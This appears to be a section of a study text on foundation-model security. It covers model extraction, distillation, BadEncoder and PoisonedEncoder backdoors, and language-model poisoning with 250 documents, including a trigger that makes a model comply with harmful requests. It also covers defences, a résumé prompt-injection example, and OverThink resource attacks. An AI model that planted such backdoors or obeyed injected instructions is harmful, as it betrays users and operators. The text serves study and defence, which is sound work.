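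### One layer of a commercial language model

Exact recovery is much harder for a large network. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that earlier methods worked only on small networks of a particular type. They themselves recovered only the last layer of a commercial model.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it first computes a vector of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the model's width. The last layer turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary size is much larger than *h*. For example, one version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

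The scores reveal the width because they cannot vary independently. In a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, the last layer contains two fixed lists of five numbers, and the scores for any prompt are a mixture of those two lists. An attacker who has seen the scores for two suitable prompts can write the scores for any third prompt as a mixture of the first two. In a model of width *h*, this takes *h* suitable prompts. The attacker therefore collects scores for many prompts and counts how many are independent of one another. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count came to 2,047.

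The commercial services did not return complete lists of scores, but customers could see some of the probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this access to reconstruct the complete lists from many queries. For under $20, they recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish.

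The width is part of the architecture, so this attack stole a hyperparameter as well as parameters. *10 security and privacy problems in large foundation models* describes how stolen hyperparameters help an attacker steal parameters, but here a single attack obtained both.

Carlini and colleagues did not recover even the last layer exactly. If a developer halved every number in that layer and doubled every number in its input vector, the scores would stay the same, so an attacker who sees only scores cannot tell the two versions apart. They recovered the layer up to an unknown transformation of this general kind. They recovered none of the other layers and saw no obvious way to do so. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which they also tested, the last layer holds about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total.

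OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance. Both OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They left open whether attacks like theirs were more dangerous to developers than distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers.

### Training rival models on a model's answers

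So far, distillation looks like the larger commercial threat. Developers also routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When Liu and colleagues tried the standard distillation method for classifiers on an encoder, it reached an accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 79.4% for StolenEncoder. It failed because it is designed for scores over categories, while an encoder returns a feature vector. Language models are easier to distil because they return text, which a developer can use directly to train another language model.

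In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and over 23 million to Moonshot. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

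Many of these campaigns sought the models' reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Providers often hide this text or show only a summary, but it is valuable for training. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security, models trained on exact traces did better than models trained on summaries.

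The evidence comes mainly from the companies that believe rivals stole from them. They can count exchanges on their own servers, but outsiders cannot check how they linked the accounts to particular rivals. Anthropic also used its February statement to argue for export controls on chips. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival's model improved, though Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the rivals had collected.

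The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the accusations in a joint advisory that names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. At least one detail in the advisory is wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out after that period, and R1 had already been released in early 2025.

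### Whether distillation is parameter stealing

Jia, Liu and Gong count it as parameter stealing when an attacker queries a classifier and trains an accurate surrogate on the results. A company that distills Claude by training a language model to reproduce Claude's answers is doing much the same. Distillation clearly isn't parameter stealing in the exact sense, though, because the distiller learns none of the original's parameters.

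A surrogate is meant to replace the original, but the companies that Anthropic describes had their own models and wanted to improve them at particular skills such as coding. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy that matches the original's performance in some domain from one that gives the same output for every input. This kind of distillation aims at the first, and the distiller would be happy with a model better than the original.

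Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's training, and that Zhipu used Claude to clean training data. Both were using the model to do work rather than imitating it, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic also reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which does not require querying the model.

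Taking hidden reasoning clearly breaches confidentiality, since the provider deliberately withheld the text, but it fits neither of the chapter's two stealing problems. A reasoning trace is an output the model produces for one request, not a parameter or a setting the developer chose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators got the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. The encoders in the chapter return a vector, so they have no reasoning text to withhold.

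### Defences against distillation

The agencies advise providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. This resembles the perturbations that Liu and colleagues tested, except that only suspected distillers receive the altered output. Honest customers are unaffected if the provider can identify the distillers, but a customer it wrongly suspects gets worse answers without knowing it. Distillers are easier to identify when a campaign runs to millions of exchanges than when a thief needs only 5,000 queries, as with Clarifai's encoder.

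Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, can require suspicious users to verify their identity, and has Claude summarise its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) is about reasoning tokens, so the reduction may not extend to ordinary answers, which a provider has to show its customers.

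According to O'Shei, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate is less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts. Anthropic describes one company that tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2%, that many attempts would produce about 24 successes.

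Hiding the reasoning also hurts legitimate users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an automated system is doing, because the reasoning is often the first sign that the system has gone wrong.

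## Corrupting or exhausting the model

*10 security and privacy problems in large foundation models* describes three integrity problems, in which an attacker wants the model to give wrong answers. Suppose an attacker wants a traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In an evasion attack, they alter the picture of the sign and leave the model unchanged. In a targeted poisoning attack, they corrupt the training so that the model misreads one particular unaltered picture. In a backdoor attack, they corrupt the training so that the model misreads any picture containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and they must later get the trigger into the picture.

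Poisoning and backdoors overlap because an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) treats backdoors planted this way as a subclass of poisoning. The distinction still matters to defenders because they can look for a backdoor's trigger in suspicious inputs, whereas targeted poisoning produces a wrong answer on an ordinary picture.

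### BadEncoder

The chapter's main example of a backdoored encoder comes from *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), whose second author is Yupei Liu, not the survey's Hongbin Liu. The attacker is either a dishonest provider or someone who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. They need the encoder, a collection of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the class they want the victim's classifier to choose, but not the victim's data or any control over how the victim trains the classifier.

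The attacker starts with the clean encoder *f* and adjusts a copy, *f*′. With one trigger *e* and one reference picture *r*, there are three quantities to minimise:

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big) \qquad L_1 = -s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big) \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here *D* is the attacker's image collection, *x* ⊕ *e* is an image with the trigger pasted on, and *s* is cosine similarity. Minimising *L*₀ gives every image with the trigger nearly the same vector as *r*, which might be a photograph of a lorry. *L*₁ keeps the vector of *r* itself unchanged, so that later classifiers still recognise the lorry, and *L*₂ does the same for ordinary images, so that customers notice nothing. A classifier that a customer trains on *f*′ learns to label vectors like the lorry's as "lorry", so it gives that label to any image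 with the trigger.

With all three terms, the attack succeeded on 99.73% of pictures with the trigger, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 76.18%, compared with 76.14% with the clean encoder. Without *L*₁, the success rate fell to 59.15%. Without *L*₂, accuracy fell to 50.08% and the attack failed, because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the lorry.

The backdoor also worked on tasks unlike the encoder's training. Jia and colleagues pre-trained an encoder on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and built a traffic-sign classifier on the backdoored version. A white square in the corner of a picture made the classifier answer "priority sign" about 99% of the time, compared with 3% for a classifier built on a clean encoder. In most of their tests, accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 1% of the clean figure. The exception was house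 numbers, where accuracy rose by about ten points, perhaps because the extra training suited those cluttered images. The attack also worked on CLIP at least 99% of the time, although Jia and colleagues did not have CLIP's training data.

The attack depends on the victim's classifier recognising the reference picture. Of three lorry photographs from the internet, one gave the 99.73% success rate and the others gave 11.64% and 0.23%. An attacker who cannot see the victim's classifier can use several pictures at once, which gave a success rate of 99.24%.

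### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

BadEncoder works only if the victim uses an encoder that the attacker has tampered with. Poisoning can also affect an honest provider's encoder, because anyone can post pictures where the provider's web crawler will find them. In 2021, Jia, Liu and Gong knew of one targeted poisoning attack on contrastive learning, by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis. It pairs the attacker's target picture with captions that name the wrong class, so it works only on encoders that learn from images and text together. The chapter left open how to poison pre-training data so that downstream classifiers become inaccurate in general.

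*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) extended targeted poisoning to encoders that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two random crops of the same picture. The attacker joins the target picture to one from the desired class, so that one crop may show mostly the target and another mostly the picture from the desired class. The encoder then learns to give the two pictures similar vectors. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the datasets, and accuracy on other pictures barely changed in most cases. Adding a trigger to the joined pictures turned the method into a backdoor attack that succeeded 96.54% of the time.

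This extended the one precedent but did not answer the chapter's question about general inaccuracy, because Liu and colleagues wanted to leave other answers intact. One per cent is also a lot of data; for CLIP, it would be four million pictures.

Souly and colleagues tested whether a percentage is the right measure. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, repeating each combination three times.

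The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model at its standard amount of data. A bigger training set did not weaken the attack, and may even help the attacker by offering more places to plant the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues similarly found that when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

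Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure, and a subtler backdoor might need more documents. Further training on clean text also weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a language model into a commercial assistant, so they have not demonstrated a complete attack on such a product. It is also unclear whether image encoders behave the same way. The *PoisonedEncoder* experiments used a poisoning rate of 1% by default, so the number of poisoned images grew with the dataset.

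### Prevention, detection and recovery

The chapter divides defences against backdoors and poisoning into prevention, detection and recovery. A customer can prevent BadEncoder by getting the encoder from a trustworthy provider, but that provider still has to keep poisoned data out of its training set. Liu and colleagues tried to filter out their own joined pictures by looking for clusters of very similar images. This worked until they cropped the pictures at random before joining them. The filter then missed nearly all the joined pictures.

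Changing the training was more effective but greatly reduced accuracy. Without random cropping, the attack on an encoder trained on CIFAR10 succeeded in only one trial in ten, but the downstream classifier's accuracy fell from about 71% to 39%. Bagging trains many encoders on small random samples of the data and has the resulting classifiers vote, so a few poisoned images can affect only a few votes. It stopped the attack completely but cut accuracy to 43%. Few providers would accept such a loss for every customer to protect a handful of pictures. Fine-tuning the finished encoder on clean images weakened the attack without this loss, but someone has to collect a large set of images known to be clean.

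Detectors classify encoders as clean or backdoored, with a trade-off between missed backdoors and false alarms. Jia and colleagues tried two detectors on BadEncoder. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class a classifier can output, and raises an alarm if one class stands out with a score above 2. The backdoored classifiers scored between 1.25 and 1.94, so it flagged none of them. MNTD learns to recognise backdoored models from hundreds of clean and backdoored examples. It was right 50% of the time on downstream classifiers, which is no better than guessing, and 52% of the time on the encoders themselves. The second test covered only six encoders, and they concede that more training examples might have helped.

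They also tried PatchGuard, which limits how much any small patch of a picture can influence the answer. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but its guaranteed accuracy against a patch of that size was zero.

Recovery has gone better. In the method of Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, a customer who notices a misclassified picture sends it to the provider, together with a correctly classified picture of the same class. The provider covers parts of the first picture in turn to find which pixels do most to make its vector differ from the second one's. Those pixels are probably the trigger. The provider then retrains the encoder with three aims:

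- The two pictures from the customer should get similar vectors.
- Ordinary pictures should keep the vectors they had before.
- Pasting the suspected trigger on an ordinary picture should not change its vector.

This is almost the reverse of BadEncoder. The second aim is the same as *L*₂, and the third undoes *L*₀. In the default test, Mudjacking cut BadEncoder's success rate from 99.82% to 2.39% and left accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from almost nothing to 73.38%.

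A customer cannot do nearly as well alone. When Liu and colleagues repaired only the downstream classifier, the best method reached 58.91% on pictures with the trigger, even when given the exact trigger. This supports one premise of the single-point-of-failure argument, that people who build products on an encoder have trouble repairing its faults. Even after the provider repairs the encoder, customers may have to retrain their classifiers.

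Mudjacking works only after somebody has noticed an attack, and it assumes that the customer who reports it is honest. It must also be able to locate the trigger. When the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image, Mudjacking reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.14% to 59.82%. The rate fell to 7.35% when Mudjacking was given the exact pattern, so the weak step was locating the trigger.

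### Evasion and certified robustness

An evasion attacker looks for a small change δ to an input *x* that alters the classifier's answer, often one too faint for a person to see. The most effective practical defence the chapter names is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and has it learn from the results:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{x} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\, \theta)$$

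The inner step searches for the change of size at most ε that maximizes the loss ℓ. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. For a classifier, ℓ measures how wrong the label is. An encoder has no labels, so the developer looks for changes that increase the contrastive loss instead.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a later attacker may find a change that the developer's search missed. Certified robustness guarantees that the classifier's output stays the same for every change below a certain size. A classifier *h* has a certified radius *R* at *x* if *h*(*x* + δ) = *h*(*x*) for every δ shorter than *R*, where the length of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

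Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier. The user adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning label has probability at least *p*, which must be above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the radius is

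$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. The user has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, known probability of error.

This gets expensive when the encoder runs on somebody else's server, because certifying one input may take 10,000 noisy copies and the customer has to pay for a feature vector for each. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) splits the work between the customer and the provider. The customer requests one vector and certifies only their own classifier, which gives a radius in the space of feature vectors. The provider then calculates how far the original image can change before its vector could move that far. Certifying an input this way takes two queries instead of 10,000. Training takes one query per image, instead of the 25 needed if the customer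 trains for 25 rounds with fresh noise each time.

Qu and colleagues also trained encoders with a penalty on a quantity that limits how far the output vector can move when the input changes by a given amount. In one test on house numbers, the average certified radius was 0.275, compared with 0.014 for an encoder that had undergone adversarial training and 0.011 for an ordinary one. This directly addresses Jia, Liu and Gong's call for encoders that make the classifiers built on them provably robust, though the guarantee is modest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, a radius of 0.275 allows each value to move by about half a per cent, which is too little to cover a large label stuck on an apple.

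Encoders also make mistakes without being attacked. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families on nine ordinary alterations, such as JPEG compression, changes in brightness and several kinds of blur. They measured the effect on each image by the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors for all its altered versions.

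Glass blurring, which imitates a view through frosted glass, did the most damage to CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When CLIP classified the images without labelled examples, glass blurring cut its accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0%, while JPEG compression cut it to 65.1%. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINO v2 model was more stable. Fine-tuning on 20,000 images made CLIP more stable under JPEG compression with almost no loss of accuracy.

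These edits are not evasion, because nobody chose them to fool the model. But an attacker can try the same edits and keep whichever one works, so they could do more damage than ordinary editing does on average.

### Prompt injection

The chapter defines evasion as adding perturbations to an input so that the model produces the output an attacker wants. Prompt injection seems to fit this definition, because the attacker changes only an input, and only after training. Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in their résumé telling the model to rank them first. The applicant gets the ranking they want without changing the model.

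The attack works differently on a language model than on an encoder. An encoder would turn the whole résumé, including the hidden sentence, into a vector. The sentence might shift that vector and change the ranking, but only as any other words would. A language model can follow the sentence as an instruction, so an attacker can make it do a different job, such as forwarding the other applications, whereas a downstream classifier can only choose among its fixed labels.

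The defences against evasion do not carry over well to prompt injection either. A certified radius covers small changes to an input, and adding a sentence is a large change. Adversarial training teaches a model to interpret an input correctly despite a perturbation, but a model under prompt injection may already have interpreted the text correctly. It has to distinguish which text comes from its user and which is only material to process. Prompt injection fits the chapter's definition of evasion in timing and goal, but it exploits the ability to follow instructions, which the chapter's encoders don't have.

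*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), a later paper by Yupei Liu, Jia, Gong and colleagues, defines prompt injection in terms of two tasks. The user gives the model a target task, which consists of an instruction and some data. The attacker alters the data so that the model carries out an injected task instead. The change need not be small or hard to see. The paper divides defences into prevention and detection, which are two of the chapter's three kinds.

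### Resource depletion

In the last of the ten problems, the attacker wants to waste the operator's time, computing power or energy. During training, they can post data online that slows the model's learning, so the provider has to train for longer. Once the model is in use, they can send inputs that take longer to process. The chapter cites work by Sanghyun Hong and colleagues, who slowed down classifiers on devices with limited computing power.

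An ordinary image encoder is hard to attack in the second way because it does the same amount of arithmetic for every picture of a given size. A network designed to save computation by stopping early on easy inputs is more vulnerable, since a carefully altered picture can make it run to the end.

Language models are more exposed because they compute each token separately, and the number of tokens depends on the request. Reasoning models are the most exposed, since they may write thousands of tokens of working before a short answer. In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in the kind of web content that such models consult when answering questions. The models used many extra tokens on the puzzles and still gave suitable answers to the original questions. A user would notice only a delay, and whoever runs the application would pay for the extra tokens.
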